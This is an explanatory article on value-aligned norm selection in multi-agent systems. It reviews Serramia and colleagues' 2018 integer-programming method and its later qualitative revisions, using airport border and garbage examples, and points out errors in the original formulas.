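# Value-aligned norm selection and Serramia et al.'s "Moral Values in Norm Decision Making"

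## The problem of choosing which norms to enact

Value-aligned norm selection is the task of choosing, from a list of candidate rules, a compatible set that best serves the moral values of the society those rules will govern. It is studied in research on multi-agent systems, which are groups of software agents, people or both that act in a shared environment. In *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2018) asked how an authority should choose when it already has the candidates, knows which of them clash or overlap, and knows at least roughly how the society ranks its values. They wrote the choice as an optimisation problem. Each candidate gets a variable that is 1 if the authority enacts it and 0 if not. Inequalities rule out sets that contain incompatible rules, and a score rewards sets that cover many candidates, cost little and promote the preferred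 values. An off-the-shelf solver such as CPLEX or Gurobi then looks for the highest-scoring set. Because the variables can only be 0 or 1, this is a binary integer program. The paper calls it a linear program, a less precise term that obscures how hard the problem can be to solve.

The motivating case is citizen lawmaking. Parlement et Citoyens is a website through which French citizens take part in drafting laws, and by November 2017 its 11 completed consultations had produced 1,411 proposed articles. Somebody has to decide which of them to take forward. Serramia and colleagues offer their method as decision support for that somebody, and mention articles on open data that might collide with articles on data privacy. (Their tests use randomly generated norms, not the French proposals.)

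### Norms and where they come from

A norm in this setting has three parts: a deontic operator (obligation, permission or prohibition), an addressee (the group of agents it applies to) and an action. "Obligation(visitors, fill in form)" is a complete norm. A norm can't include a condition such as "at night"; conditions appear only in later versions. *Automated Synthesis of Compact Normative Systems* describes norms more loosely, as patterns of behaviour that a society expects of its members. It adds that norms also help individuals by ruling out courses of action they would otherwise have to consider.

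Most earlier work was about producing norms. In norm emergence, agents work out rules for the situations they run into, and the useful rules spread through the group. In norm synthesis, a designer produces the rules, often after watching how agents behave and what results. Morales, a co-author of the 2018 paper, wrote synthesis strategies that generate traffic rules under which cars avoid collisions. Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020) explain in *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* that norm selection starts later, when the candidates already exist, whoever wrote them, and the open question is which to enact. The method cannot come up with a rule nobody proposed, so even good optimisation cannot make up for a poor list of candidates.

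Serramia Amoros (2021), in *Value-aligned norm selection*, the doctoral thesis that came out of the project, credits the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge with first having the idea. *Automating Decision Making to Help Establish Norm-Based Regulations*, a three-page abstract by Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues at the 2017 AAMAS conference, the main conference on multi-agent systems, dealt only with coverage and cost. The long manuscript of the same title (Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues, 2017) already had a section on moral values. It put the values in a strict order and allowed norms to support a value but never to harm one.

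A companion paper, "Exploiting moral values to choose the right norms", followed on 2 February 2018 in the value alignment session of the first conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, according to the programme (AAAI/ACM, 2018). Serramia's (2018) student abstract for the same conference, *Ethics in norm decision making*, summarises that version and says the group was adding degrees of promotion and demotion, as well as value orders with ties and incomparable values. Both additions are in the paper the group presented in Stockholm that July.

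### Relations among the candidates

An authority cannot judge candidate norms one at a time, because some conflict and others duplicate each other. Serramia and colleagues distinguish three relations between pairs of norms. Two norms are exclusive when they are incompatible, and substitutable when they are interchangeable. One norm generalises another when it covers everything the narrower norm regulates; the general norm is the parent and the narrower one its child.

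The candidates and these relations form a norm net, and any subset of the candidates is a norm system. A norm system is conflict-free if no two of its members are exclusive. It is non-redundant if no member generalises another, directly or through intermediate norms, and no two members are substitutable. Substitutability is transitive here, so if a can replace b and b can replace c, then a and c may not appear together. A norm system that is conflict-free and non-redundant is sound.

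The authors' running example is border control at an international airport, with five candidates:

- n1: all passengers may cross the border.
- n2: all passengers must register their passport.
- n3: all passengers must fill in a form.
- n4: local passengers must fill in a form.
- n5: visitors must fill in a form.

Norm n1 is exclusive with n2 and n3 because, as Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues explain, an authority cannot require passengers to complete a step and also let them simply walk across. Norms n2 and n3 are substitutable, since either one lets the authority identify who is crossing. Norm n3 generalises n4 and n5.

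To encode this for a solver, let x1 be 1 if the authority enacts n1 and 0 otherwise, and likewise for the other norms. Each relation becomes an inequality.

| Relation | Norms | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity | n1 and n2 | x1 + x2 ≤ 1 |
| Exclusivity | n1 and n3 | x1 + x3 ≤ 1 |
| Substitutability | n2 and n3 | x2 + x3 ≤ 1 |
| Generalisation | n3 and n4 | x3 + x4 ≤ 1 |
| Generalisation | n3 and n5 | x3 + x5 ≤ 1 |
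| Not all children of n3 | n4 and n5 | x4 + x5 < 2 |

Larger nets also need a constraint of the same form between each norm and its ancestors beyond its parents. Exclusivity and substitutability produce the same inequality, so the solver treats mutually exclusive norms and substitutable norms the same way.

Five norms have ten possible pairs, and each row of the table rules out one of them. The four that remain are {n1, n4}, {n1, n5}, {n2, n4} and {n2, n5}, the same four that Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues list. No larger set is possible, because n3 can't be combined with any other norm, and any three of the remaining norms include either both n1 and n2 or both n4 and n5.

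The set {n1, n4} lets everyone cross freely but also obliges locals to fill in a form, which is the same kind of clash that made n1 and n3 exclusive. The set is still allowed because a child norm does not inherit its parent's relations, and the net records a conflict between n1 and n3 but none between n1 and n4. In the 2020 version of the example, Serramia and colleagues made free crossing exclusive with the narrower duties to fill in a form as well.

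So soundness depends on the quality of the record of relations, which "Moral Values in Norm Decision Making" assumes the authority already has. Compiling that record takes a fair amount of work. The French consultations averaged about 128 proposals each, or roughly 8,000 pairs to compare per consultation. Serramia et al. leave the automatic discovery of relations to future work.

### The rule about children

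The last row of the table rules out enacting n4 and n5 together. Locals and visitors make up all the passengers, so enacting both norms amounts to enacting n3, and the authority can simply enact n3 instead. The rule also excludes {n1, n4, n5}, which would bring back the conflict between n1 and n3. The 2018 definition of soundness does not include this rule, so {n1, n4, n5} is sound by that definition and only the separate constraint excludes it. Serramia and colleagues moved the rule into the definition in 2020.

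The reasoning holds only if the children together cover everything the parent covers. Suppose the net listed only two norms under the general duty n3, a form duty for minors and another for diplomats. Enacting both would cover much less than n3 does, but the constraint would still forbid enacting them together.

The 2018 paper also misstates the constraint. As printed, it requires the number of selected children of a norm to be strictly less than the number of children it has. At most one child of a norm with two children can then be selected, but an only child can never enter any norm system, even alone. This cannot have been intended, because Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues remark that any single norm satisfies all the constraints by itself. The 2020 paper corrects the error by applying the constraint only to norms with more than one child.

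The constraint as printed does not affect the airport example, since n3 has two children, but it might affect the timing tests. Three of the ten tree shapes that Serramia and colleagues generated are chains in which each norm has at most one child. If they coded the constraint as printed, the solver could pick only the top norm of each chain.

The same scheme can include existing law. If the authority wants to keep a norm already in force, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues fix its variable at 1 and let the solver choose among the other norms. For instance, an existing duty to go through passport control is exclusive with n1, so keeping that duty rules n1 out. If the authority is willing to repeal old norms, it leaves their variables free, and the solver treats them like new candidates.

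### Representation power, cost and budget

The constraints leave many sound norm systems, so the authority needs a way to rank them. The method uses two criteria before taking values into account.

Representation power measures how much of the candidate list a norm stands for. "Moral Values in Norm Decision Making" treats every candidate as acceptable in itself and aims to honour as many as possible, and a general norm in a sense honours its children too. The paper requires only that a norm has at least as much representation power as any norm it generalises, and that the power of a norm system is the sum of its members' powers. It proposes two ways to calculate a norm's power. Inclusion power counts the norm and every norm beneath it, so n3 gets 3 and the other four get 1 each. Generalisation power gives 1 to every norm that has no parent and splits a parent's power equally among its children,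 so n1, n2 and n3 get 1 each, while n4 and n5 get ½ each.

Whether the airport ends up with one broad duty or two narrower rules depends on the choice between inclusion power and generalisation power, a bookkeeping convention that "Moral Values in Norm Decision Making" leaves to the decision maker. Under inclusion power, {n3} wins with 3, against 2 for each of the four pairs. Under generalisation power, the pairs tie at 1.5 and {n3} gets only 1.

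Cost covers the expense of establishing and enforcing a norm. It can also cover social or political consequences, provided someone can put a number on them. Costs add up across a norm system, and the total may not exceed a budget b. The problem without values is then to find a sound norm system with as much representation power and as little cost as possible, within the budget. These two aims pull against each other, so the authors merge them into one score. For any non-empty norm system it is

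w_r × (representation power / R_max) + w_c × (1 − cost / b)

where the weights w_r and w_c add up to 1, and R_max is the total representation power of the norms that have no parent.

Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues work through the airport example with equal weights, generalisation power and a budget of 5. Free crossing (n1) costs nothing, the full form duty (n3) costs 5, and the other three norms cost 2 each. The solver returns {n1}, which scores 0.67, compared with 0.55 for {n1, n4} and 0.47 for {n2}. They then raise the cost of n1 to 6, on the grounds that an unchecked border could cause trouble with neighbouring countries. This puts n1 over budget, so the solver returns {n2} instead.

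The budget b caps spending, and because the score divides cost by b, it also sets how heavily each unit of cost weighs. For example, when the score uses inclusion power and n1 still costs 6, {n3} scores 0.30 at a budget of 5, below the cheaper single norms at 0.40. At a budget of 10, {n3} scores 0.55, the highest of any option. The authority could afford n3 in both cases, but doubling the budget changed the choice by reducing the weight of cost. An authority that treats b only as a spending limit would not expect this.

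### How hard the problem is

Both versions of the work include a proof that the problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. The proof starts from maximum independent set, a problem already known to be NP-hard, in which the goal is to find the largest set of points in a network with no line between any two. It turns each point into a norm and each line into an exclusivity relation, and gives every norm a representation power of 1. A conflict-free norm system is then exactly a set of points with no lines between them, and the one with the most representation power is the largest such set. A fast method for norm selection would therefore also solve maximum independent set quickly.

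Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues make this argument in the 2017 manuscript, where the problem does not yet include costs. The 2018 proof adds a cost of 1 per norm and a budget large enough for all of them, and the argument as written no longer holds. Serramia and colleagues define a norm system as optimal when no other system has both more representation power and a lower cost. If every norm adds 1 to both representation power and cost, a system with more representation power always has a higher cost, so even the empty set counts as optimal. Giving cost a weight of zero in the merged score corrects the proof.

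A smaller gap arises because both versions call exclusivity "intransitive". In the sense spelled out for generalisation, this would mean that three norms can never all exclude one another, but the networks in the proof may well contain such triangles. The conclusion still holds because maximum independent set remains NP-hard on networks without triangles.

NP-hardness means that nobody knows a method guaranteed to solve every instance in a time that grows only moderately with the number of norms. Such methods do exist for ordinary linear programs, whose variables may take fractional values. Checking every subset is infeasible, since the number of subsets of 1,411 proposals has 425 digits. But NP-hardness concerns the worst case and is a poor guide to the instances an authority would actually meet. Solvers rule out large groups of subsets without checking each one, and Serramia and colleagues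 report solving generated problems with 5,000 norms in minutes. A solver that runs out of time can also return the best norm system found so far, with a bound on how much better the optimum could be.

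## Turning ranked values into a score and solving for the best set

Representation power and cost are already numbers, but a society's values come as a ranking. To combine all three in one objective, Serramia and colleagues turn the ranking into a number for each value, multiply that number by how far a norm promotes or demotes the value, and add up the products. Their guiding principle is that the more preferred the values a norm system supports, the better the system is.

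### From a ranking to a graph

A value system in the 2018 method is a set of moral values with a partial order over them. For any two values, the authority can state that the society prefers one, state that it ranks them equally, or state nothing. The authority draws these judgements as a graph, with an arrow from a preferred value to a less preferred one and a plain line between equal values. Two values are incomparable if no path connects them.

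Serramia and colleagues give an example with four values. The society prefers v1 to v3 and ranks v1 and v4 equally, while v2 has no link to the others. The first step makes the graph consistent by adding an arrow from v4 to v3, since v4 is equal to v1 and so must also rank above v3. The second step replaces the plain line between v1 and v4 with an arrow, because the later calculation needs a directed acyclic graph, which has only arrows and no route that leads back to its starting point. The direction of the new arrow is chosen by coin toss.

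The toss is fair over many runs, but any single run ranks one of two equal values above the other. With three equal values, if a separate toss settles each pair, the arrows form a circle one time in four, and the next step has no starting point. Putting the tied values in a random order would prevent the circle.

### From the graph to a number for each value

Each value v then gets a value utility:

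u(v) = ε + the sum of u(w) over every value w immediately below v

A value w is immediately below v if the society prefers v to w and no third value lies between them. The number ε is a new random draw for each value, greater than 0 and at most 1, so that two different sets of values are very unlikely to get the same total.

Suppose the toss in the example places v1 above v4, and every ε is 0.5. Starting from the bottom of the ranking, v3 gets 0.5, v4 gets 1 and v1 gets 1.5. The isolated v2 gets 0.5. So v1 counts 1.5 times as much as v4, although the society ranks them equally. The opposite toss would have swapped their numbers.

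Serramia and colleagues write that chance decides which of two incomparable values gets the higher utility. This fairly describes v2 and v3, which each get a single random draw. But the utility of v1 is the sum of three draws, so if the draws are uniform, v2 comes out above v1 only one time in 24. In practice, an authority that declines to compare the two has therefore ranked v2 lower. In the thesis, Serramia Amoros replaces partial orders with complete rankings, which allow ties but no incomparable values, arguing that partial orders force arbitrary assumptions about incomparable values.

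Two runs on identical inputs can also produce different sets of recommended norms because of the random draws. An authority that has to defend its choice could rerun the program a few times to see whether the result changes.

The formula also counts some values more than once. Suppose the society prefers v1 to both v2 and v3, prefers each of those to v4, and leaves v2 and v3 uncompared. The utility of v1 then includes that of v4 twice, once through v2 and once through v3. With every ε at 0.5, v1 gets a utility of 2.5. If the authority had called v2 and v3 equal, the coin toss would have put one above the other, making the graph a single chain and giving v1 a utility of 2. So whether v2 and v3 are called equal or incomparable changes the weight of v1, which isn't part of that comparison. When several of these diamond-shaped arrangements are stacked, the utility at the top more than doubles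 with each one.

Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues used a different formula in 2017, with 1 in place of ε and a sum over all lower values, not just the ones immediately below. It gives four strictly ranked values scores of 8, 4, 2 and 1, so a norm that promotes only the top value beats a norm that promotes the other three by 8 to 7. With every ε set to 1, the 2018 formula does not guarantee that the top value outweighs the rest combined. It gives the same four values scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, so the norm that promotes the other three wins by 6 to 4.

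### From values to norms

A support rate links each norm to each value with a number from −1 to 1. A rate of 1 means the norm totally promotes the value, −1 means it totally demotes it, and 0 means it has no effect on it. Serramia uses a planning example to explain why degrees are needed. Permitting a building in a park demotes ecology, but less than permitting someone to cut down a large forest. An authority might give these two norms rates of −0.3 and −0.9 for ecology. The 2018 method doesn't include a procedure for choosing these numbers.

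The value support of a norm is the sum, over all values, of the norm's support rate for each value times that value's utility. The value support of a norm system is the sum of the value support of its norms.

Serramia and colleagues prove that this score is responsive (their Lemma 2): if the authority replaces one norm in a system with another that has higher value support, the value support of the whole system rises. This follows because the total is a sum and all the other terms stay the same.

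This is a weak guarantee. The lemma ranks norms by score, so it does not ensure that a norm serving a more preferred value beats one serving a less preferred value. A norm that promotes the top value at a rate of 0.2 can lose to one that promotes the second value at a rate of 1. The lemma also ignores soundness. For example, replacing n4 with n1 in the airport system {n2, n4} might raise the score, but n1 and n2 are incompatible. The lemma covers only one-for-one swaps. In 2017, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues also proved monotonicity, meaning that adding a norm always improves a system. That was true while norms could only promote values. Once norms can also demote values, adding one can lower the total, and the 2018 lemma no longer includes the claim.

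### The full objective

With values added, the score that the solver maximises is

w_r × (representation power / R_max) + w_c × (y − cost / b) + w_v × (value support / V_max)

The three weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. R_max and the budget b are the same as before. V_max is the sum of the value supports of all candidates, including those the authority could never enact together.

The variable y is 1 if the norm system contains at least one norm and 0 if it is empty. Two inequalities enforce this: y ≤ the number of selected norms ≤ M × y, where M is any number larger than the number of candidates. Without y, the cost term would be w_c × (1 − cost / b), which would give the empty set the full w_c because it costs nothing. Including y makes the empty set score zero instead. This favours enacting at least one norm, since adding a free norm to the empty set raises the cost term from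 zero to w_c, even if the norm does some harm to the society's values.

V_max is meant to bring value support onto the same scale as the other two terms. This worked in the 2017 version because every norm had positive value support, so no selection could exceed the total. It fails when norms can also demote values. If one candidate has a value support of 5 and another has −4, then V_max is 1, and the first norm alone contributes five times w_v. If the positive and negative supports cancel out, the formula divides by zero. If the negative supports outweigh the positive ones, V_max is negative, and norm systems score higher for demoting the preferred values.

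### The airport example, recalculated

The paper's example falls into this last case. It uses two values, free movement (v1) and safety (v2), and the society prefers free movement. Norm n1, which lets everyone cross the border, has support rates of 1 for free movement and −1 for safety. The other four norms have the opposite rates. The example sets w_v to 1 and the other weights to 0, so only values count. Serramia and colleagues report that the solver finds two equally good solutions, {n1, n4} and {n1, n5}.

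The printed formulas give a different result. If both random draws are 0.5, safety has a utility of 0.5 and free movement a utility of 1. The value support of n1 is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and that of every other norm is −1 + 0.5 = −0.5. Adding n4 to n1 brings the total down to zero, so {n1} alone has the highest value support.

However, the solver maximises value support divided by V_max. Here V_max is 0.5 − 4 × 0.5 = −1.5, and dividing by a negative number reverses the order.

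| Norm system | Value support | Value support / V_max | Value support, ignoring demotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| {n1} | 0.5 | −0.33 | 1 |
| {n1, n4} or {n1, n5} | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| {n2}, {n3}, {n4} or {n5} | −0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| {n2, n4} or {n2, n5} | −1 | 0.67 | 1 |

A solver given the objective as printed would choose {n2, n4} or {n2, n5}, the systems that most harm the value the society prefers. This happens whichever numbers are drawn, because the utility of safety cancels out, n1 always scores ε1 and the others −ε1, and V_max is always −3 × ε1.

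The reported answer appears only in the last column, where norms get credit for the values they promote but no penalty for those they demote. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues used that rule in 2017, when they worked the same example with utilities of 2 and 1 and got the same two solutions. The group most likely kept the answer from that manuscript when it added demotion to the model. The figure accompanying the 2018 example also omits demotion "for simplicity".

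The error still matters when the other criteria count. In the earlier calculation without values, with free crossing at no cost and a budget of 5, {n1} scored best under generalisation power. With the same figures and a weight of one third on each of the three criteria, {n1} scores 0.33 and {n2, n4} scores 0.46, so adding the society's preference for free movement makes the program drop the free-crossing rule. Dividing by the sum of the absolute values of the value supports, here 2.5, would fix the problem, giving {n1} a score of 0.51 and {n2, n4} a score of 0.10.

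Serramia and colleagues returned to border control in 2020 and restated the 2018 utilities with 1 in place of ε. They considered only promotion, leaving demotion to future work, and did not correct the example or the normaliser there.

### Solving times without values

The experiments in the 2018 paper measure how long the solver takes. They can't show whether it picks good norms, because the norms are randomly generated and have no content.

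The first batch of problems leaves values out and gives representation and cost equal weight. Serramia and colleagues generated problems with 500, 1,000 and 5,000 norms, arranged in generalisation trees of ten different shapes. Each tree was equally likely to have the chosen shape or to be a single norm. They combined these with three levels of exclusivity and three budgets of 25%, 50% and 75% of the total cost of the norms without parents. They generated 100 problems for each combination, 27,000 in all, and solved them on a PC with an Intel Core i5 processor.

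The best predictor of difficulty found in "Moral Values in Norm Decision Making" was the number of generalisation relations divided by the number of exclusivity relations. In the 9,000 problems with 1,000 norms, solving times were close to zero when this ratio was high and climbed steeply as it approached zero. The paper's explanation is that selecting a general norm eliminates its whole tree at once, whereas an exclusivity relation between two general norms makes the solver examine the narrower norms beneath them. A larger budget slowed the solver only slightly.

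However, for a given number of norms and level of exclusivity, the generator produced more exclusivity relations whenever it produced fewer generalisations. The problems with low ratios therefore had more conflicts as well as fewer trees, and either difference could explain the longer times.

The hardest problems, those with no generalisation, had average maximum times of 1.6 seconds for 500 norms, 7 seconds for 1,000 and 280 seconds for 5,000. (The paper's conclusion rounds the last figure down to "at most 4 minutes".) Solving for 5,000 norms took forty times as long as for 1,000, but this is still manageable for a decision that an authority makes only occasionally. The 1,411 French proposals would be a moderate load if their conflicts resemble those in the generated problems.

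### Solving times with values

For the second batch, Serramia and colleagues kept the hardest structure, with no generalisation, and gave all three criteria equal weight. They used one value for every 33 norms, the proportion they had found hardest, which comes to about 150 values for 5,000 norms. For each pair of values, the generator chose at random whether the first was preferred, the second was preferred, the two were equal or they were unrelated. Independent choices would almost certainly create circular preferences even among 15 values, and Serramia and colleagues do not describe how they removed them.

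The tests varied the proportions of norms supporting the most and least preferred values, and how much the number of values differs from norm to norm. In the 20%–80% split, for instance, 20% of the norms support the most preferred values and 80% the least preferred. The table gives median solving times in seconds.

| Setting | 1,000 norms | 5,000 norms |
|---|---|---|
| No values | 6.28 | 199.39 |
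| Random values | 6.82 | 227.27 |
| 50%–50% split | 6.36 | 192.15 |
| 20%–80% split | 6.37 | 190.91 |
| 80%–20% split | 6.28 | 221.99 |
| Low variability | 6.17 | 226.83 |
| Medium variability | 6.20 | 216.37 |
| High variability | 6.14 | 204.97 |

Adding values increases solving time only slightly. The largest increase is 14%, for 5,000 norms with random values (up to 20% according to the paper's text), and the 20%–80% split is about 4% faster than using no values. With 500 norms, every setting took between 1.59 and 1.68 seconds. Serramia and colleagues explain the pattern by how much the norms differ in value support. The solver has to compare many near-equal combinations when most norms score about the same, but it can discard some norms early if they score far lower than the rest.

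All support rates in these runs were 1, so the group never tested demotion. V_max was positive in every run, so the reversal in the airport example could not have occurred. The timings also don't measure how the solver performs when value supports have mixed signs, a case the 2018 model added to the earlier one. For a later version of the problem, Serramia Amoros reports solving times of about 50 seconds for 5,000 norms at medium hardness.

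## How the authors revised the method

In 2020, three of the authors argued that the scoring in "Moral Values in Norm Decision Making" could work against its own guiding principle. They pointed out that an authority may know that a passport check promotes safety without knowing whether the support rate is 0.4 or 0.6, and a forced guess can bias the result. They also objected to adding up the scores, because many norms that serve a minor value can then outweigh one norm that serves the top value. In *Value-aligned AI*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar call these "mediocre norms", which neither promote nor demote the most preferred values but each have a small positive score because they promote something else.

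### The seven-norm example

The 2020 paper returns to the airport border, now with seven candidates:

- n1: everyone may cross the border.
- n2: everyone must show an ID.
- n3: everyone must show a passport.
- n4: everyone must pass a security check.
- n5: everyone must fill in a customs form.
- n6: foreign travellers must fill in a customs form.
- n7: local travellers must fill in a customs form.

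Norm n1 promotes free movement, and the other six promote safety. Norm n1 is exclusive with all the others, n2 and n3 are substitutable, and n5 generalises n6 and n7. The society prefers free movement to safety.

If each random draw is replaced with 1, the 2018 formula gives safety a utility of 1 and free movement a utility of 2. {n1} then scores 2 and {n3, n4, n5} scores 3, so the authority would enact three safety duties even though the society puts free movement first.

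This comparison counts only promotion. In the 2018 airport example, each norm also demoted the opposite value at a rate of −1. With those rates, {n1} would have a value support of 1 and {n3, n4, n5} would have −3, so the method would choose {n1}, which promotes the top value. The objection is therefore strongest for norms that don't affect the top value, and a passport check arguably does affect it.

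### Three steps from values to norm systems

The qualitative method needs a ranking of the values, with ties allowed, and a yes-or-no judgment of whether each norm promotes each value. It leaves out representation power and cost, so it chooses among the sound norm systems by values alone.

It starts with induction, which takes the set of norms that support each value and ranks these sets in the same order as the values. Here {n1} ranks above {n2, n3, n4, n5, n6, n7}.

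Grounding then turns this into a ranking of single norms. It uses lex-cel (lexicographic excellence), a method from social choice theory, the study of how to combine preferences. Giulia Bernardi, Roberto Lucchetti and Stefano Moretti published it in 2019. For each norm, lex-cel counts how many sets at each rank contain it. It compares two norms by their counts at the top rank and moves down a rank only if they are equal, much as a dictionary orders words letter by letter. Serramia and colleagues put every subset that the induction step did not rank into one bottom class, which doesn't affect the result because lex-cel ignores the lowest rank. Each norm appears in 64 of the 128 subsets of the seven norms, so n1 gets the counts (1, 0, 63) and each safety norm gets (0, 1, 63). n1 therefore ranks above the safety norms because its first count is higher.

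The last step, lifting, turns the ranking of single norms into a ranking of norm systems. For this the authors devised anti-lex-cel, which counts how many of a system's norms fall in each rank and again compares the counts from the top rank down. The system {n1, n2, n4} gets (1, 2), {n1} gets (1, 0) and {n2, n4, n5} gets (0, 3), so they rank in that order. Since {n1, n2, n4} contains exclusive norms, the best sound system is {n1}.

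Anti-lex-cel satisfies two axioms that the authors set for any such ranking:

- Order dominance: a single norm ranks above any set made up only of less preferred norms.
- Size dominance: adding a norm to a norm system always improves it.

Size dominance is the monotonicity property of the 2017 version, which returns here along with the restriction to promotion.

The induction step has a gap when two values are promoted by exactly the same norms. Suppose a society ranks v1 above v2 and v2 above v3, where v1 and v3 are each promoted only by norm a, and v2 only by norm b. Then {a} must rank at least as high as {b} because v1 ranks above v2, and {b} at least as high as {a} because v2 ranks above v3. By the paper's definition the two sets tie, and so do the norms, although only a promotes the top value. Counting each norm's promoted values directly would avoid this.

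The 2020 paper also requires that exclusive norms never promote the same value. Lawmakers often consider rival proposals for the same end, and an authority would have to record these as substitutable rather than exclusive, though the change makes no difference to the solver.

### Turning the ranking back into weights

To avoid listing every norm system in order, Serramia and colleagues encode the ranking as a binary integer program. Each norm gets a weight:

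weight of a norm = 1 + the total weight of all strictly less preferred norms

The six safety norms weigh 1 each, which gives n1 a weight of 7. The solver then maximises

7x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + x6 + x7

subject to the soundness constraints. No sound set of safety norms scores more than 3, so the solution is {n1}. The authors prove that these weights always reproduce the anti-lex-cel ranking. The method still adds up numbers, but it derives them from the ranking in such a way that lower-ranked norms can never add up to a higher-ranked one.

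The weights grow very fast with the number of classes. With r classes of m norms each, a norm in the top class weighs (m + 1)^(r−1). With 33 norms per class, twelve classes give a top weight of about 7 × 10^16. Standard double-precision arithmetic represents every whole number exactly only up to about 9 × 10^15, so a solver using it would compute the same total weight for some norm systems whose true totals differ.

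Problems can arise much earlier, because Gurobi and CPLEX by default stop once they have shown a solution to be within 0.01% of the optimum. With four classes of 33 norms, a top-class norm weighs 39,304, so adding or removing one bottom-class norm changes the total by less than that tolerance. An authority could avoid large weights by first maximising the number of top-class norms, then fixing that number as a constraint and moving on to the next class.

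### What strict priority costs

Order dominance removes the problem of mediocre norms by ruling out all trade-offs between ranks. If one norm promotes the top value and conflicts with a thousand norms that promote the second, the method selects the one norm. The yes-or-no input makes this stricter, since a norm that barely promotes the top value counts as much as one that promotes it greatly. Whether this is better than the 2018 method depends on the society. Some people who prefer free movement to safety would still accept a short delay for a large gain in safety, and a ranking alone can't represent that preference.

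The old problem returns when values tie. If the society ranks free movement and safety equally, all seven norms fall into one class and each has a weight of 1. The solver then picks three safety norms and none for free movement, only because more safety norms are compatible with one another. A group that wants more safety rules could therefore gain by splitting one proposal into three.

Serramia Amoros uses a more balanced list in the thesis. Two norms promote free movement (permitting people to cross and prohibiting baggage scans), and two promote safety (requiring passports and requiring baggage scans). When the two values are tied, this list has four equally good solutions, two of which combine one norm for each value. The society's preferences are the same in both examples, but the number of compatible norms proposed by each side differs.

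Counting norms also leaves out how much each one does. When safety ranks first, the 2020 paper names {n2, n4, n5} and {n3, n4, n5} as the solutions. But replacing n5 with n6 or n7 gives the same counts, so there are six solutions. The solver therefore picks between a customs form for everyone and one for foreigners only. In the 2018 method, inclusion power would at least have favoured the form for everyone.

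### Degrees of promotion and harm

The thesis then replaces yes and no with ordered labels, such as "strongly promotes", "promotes", "neutral", "demotes" and "strongly demotes". *Building rankings encompassing multiple criteria to support qualitative decision-making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2023) presents this version for any choice among options that meet several criteria to different degrees. To choose norms, an authority can treat each value as a criterion.

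The new grounding method, multi-criteria lex-cel, builds a profile of numbers for each norm. It starts with the top-ranked values and counts how many the norm strongly promotes, minus how many it strongly demotes. It does the same for each weaker pair of labels, then repeats the process for the values at each lower rank. The profile lists the results in that order. Multi-criteria lex-cel ranks norms by comparing their profiles number by number, and anti-lex-cel can then turn the resulting ranking of norms into a ranking of norm systems. Because multi-criteria lex-cel counts values and not sets of norms, it also closes the gap in the induction step.

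Serramia and colleagues illustrate the ranking with five unnamed options and four criteria, one ranked first and three tied below it. An option that mildly helps the top criterion and affects nothing else comes first, ahead of one that strongly helps a lower criterion. An option that strongly harms the top criterion comes last, even though it strongly helps a lower one.

Labels of different strengths can't offset each other, even among equally ranked values, so one strong promotion outweighs any number of moderate demotions. The authors defend this as a way to reward excellence, but acknowledge that the right hierarchy of labels depends on the application. Their case study applies the method to hospital admission norms, such as one that permits hospitals to admit incoming patients.

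Allowing demotion also creates a problem for the lifting step, because anti-lex-cel gives every norm a positive weight, even one that strongly demotes the top value. Such a norm ranks last, but adding it still counts as an improvement if it is compatible with the rest. An authority using anti-lex-cel would therefore first have to remove any candidates it considers worse than no norm.

### Deriving support rates from judgements of actions

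The group continued to use numerical scores. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2023) addresses the complaint that support rates are hard to supply by proposing a way to calculate them. The method is based on the idea that people use values to judge actions and norms to regulate them, so an authority can work out how a norm affects a value from the action they have in common.

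Each value v comes with two judgements of an action a, both between −1 and 1. α⁺ measures how praiseworthy it is to perform the action, and α⁻ measures how praiseworthy it is to skip it. Negative numbers mean blame. They can't both be positive or both be negative, but one can be zero. Helping at an accident might have an α⁺ of 1 and an α⁻ of −1, while giving to charity might have an α⁺ of 1 and an α⁻ of 0.

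The linear promotion function turns these judgements into a support rate:

- Obligation: (α⁺ − α⁻) / 2
- Permission: k × (α⁺ − α⁻) / 2
- Prohibition: −(α⁺ − α⁻) / 2

The authority chooses k between 0 and 1. A low k gives obligations and prohibitions more weight than permissions, and at k = 1 a permission counts as much as an obligation.

Each value also gets a numerical weight, called its relevance. The weight follows the 2017 formula (1 plus the sum over everything ranked lower), but it counts each rank once and gives tied values the same number, so the method no longer needs the coin tosses and random draws of 2018. A norm's score is still the sum of its support rates, each multiplied by the matching weight, but the solver no longer divides by V_max, so the sign reversal in the 2018 airport example can't occur.

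The worked example is a game in which agents find garbage in their way. The society prefers civility (relevance 2) to timeliness (relevance 1). The three candidate norms are incompatible or redundant with one another, so the authority can enact only one. With k = 1, the norms score as follows.

| Norm | Rate for civility | Rate for timeliness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents must clean up garbage in their way | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
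| Agents must clean up all garbage they see | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Agents may kick garbage out of their way | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The solver chooses the duty to clean up garbage in one's way. But Serramia and colleagues note that no relevance function is universally right, and the result depends on the one they picked. With timeliness kept at 1, different numbers for civility lead to different choices, even though they all fit the same ranking. Below 1.25, all three norms score negative, so the best choice is to enact none of them. Between 1.25 and 5, the solver chooses the same duty as before. Above 5, agents must clean up all the garbage they see.

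The linear function also rewards obligations to do things that are good to do but acceptable to skip, which philosophers call supererogatory. Serramia Amoros had objected to this in the thesis, arguing that picking up litter is good but should hardly be compulsory. The thesis offers a second promotion function that gives no credit for obliging such an action and some credit for permitting it, where permitting means recommending. With that function and the same judgements, all three garbage norms would score negative. A permission to clean up would score above zero, but the list of norms doesn't include one.

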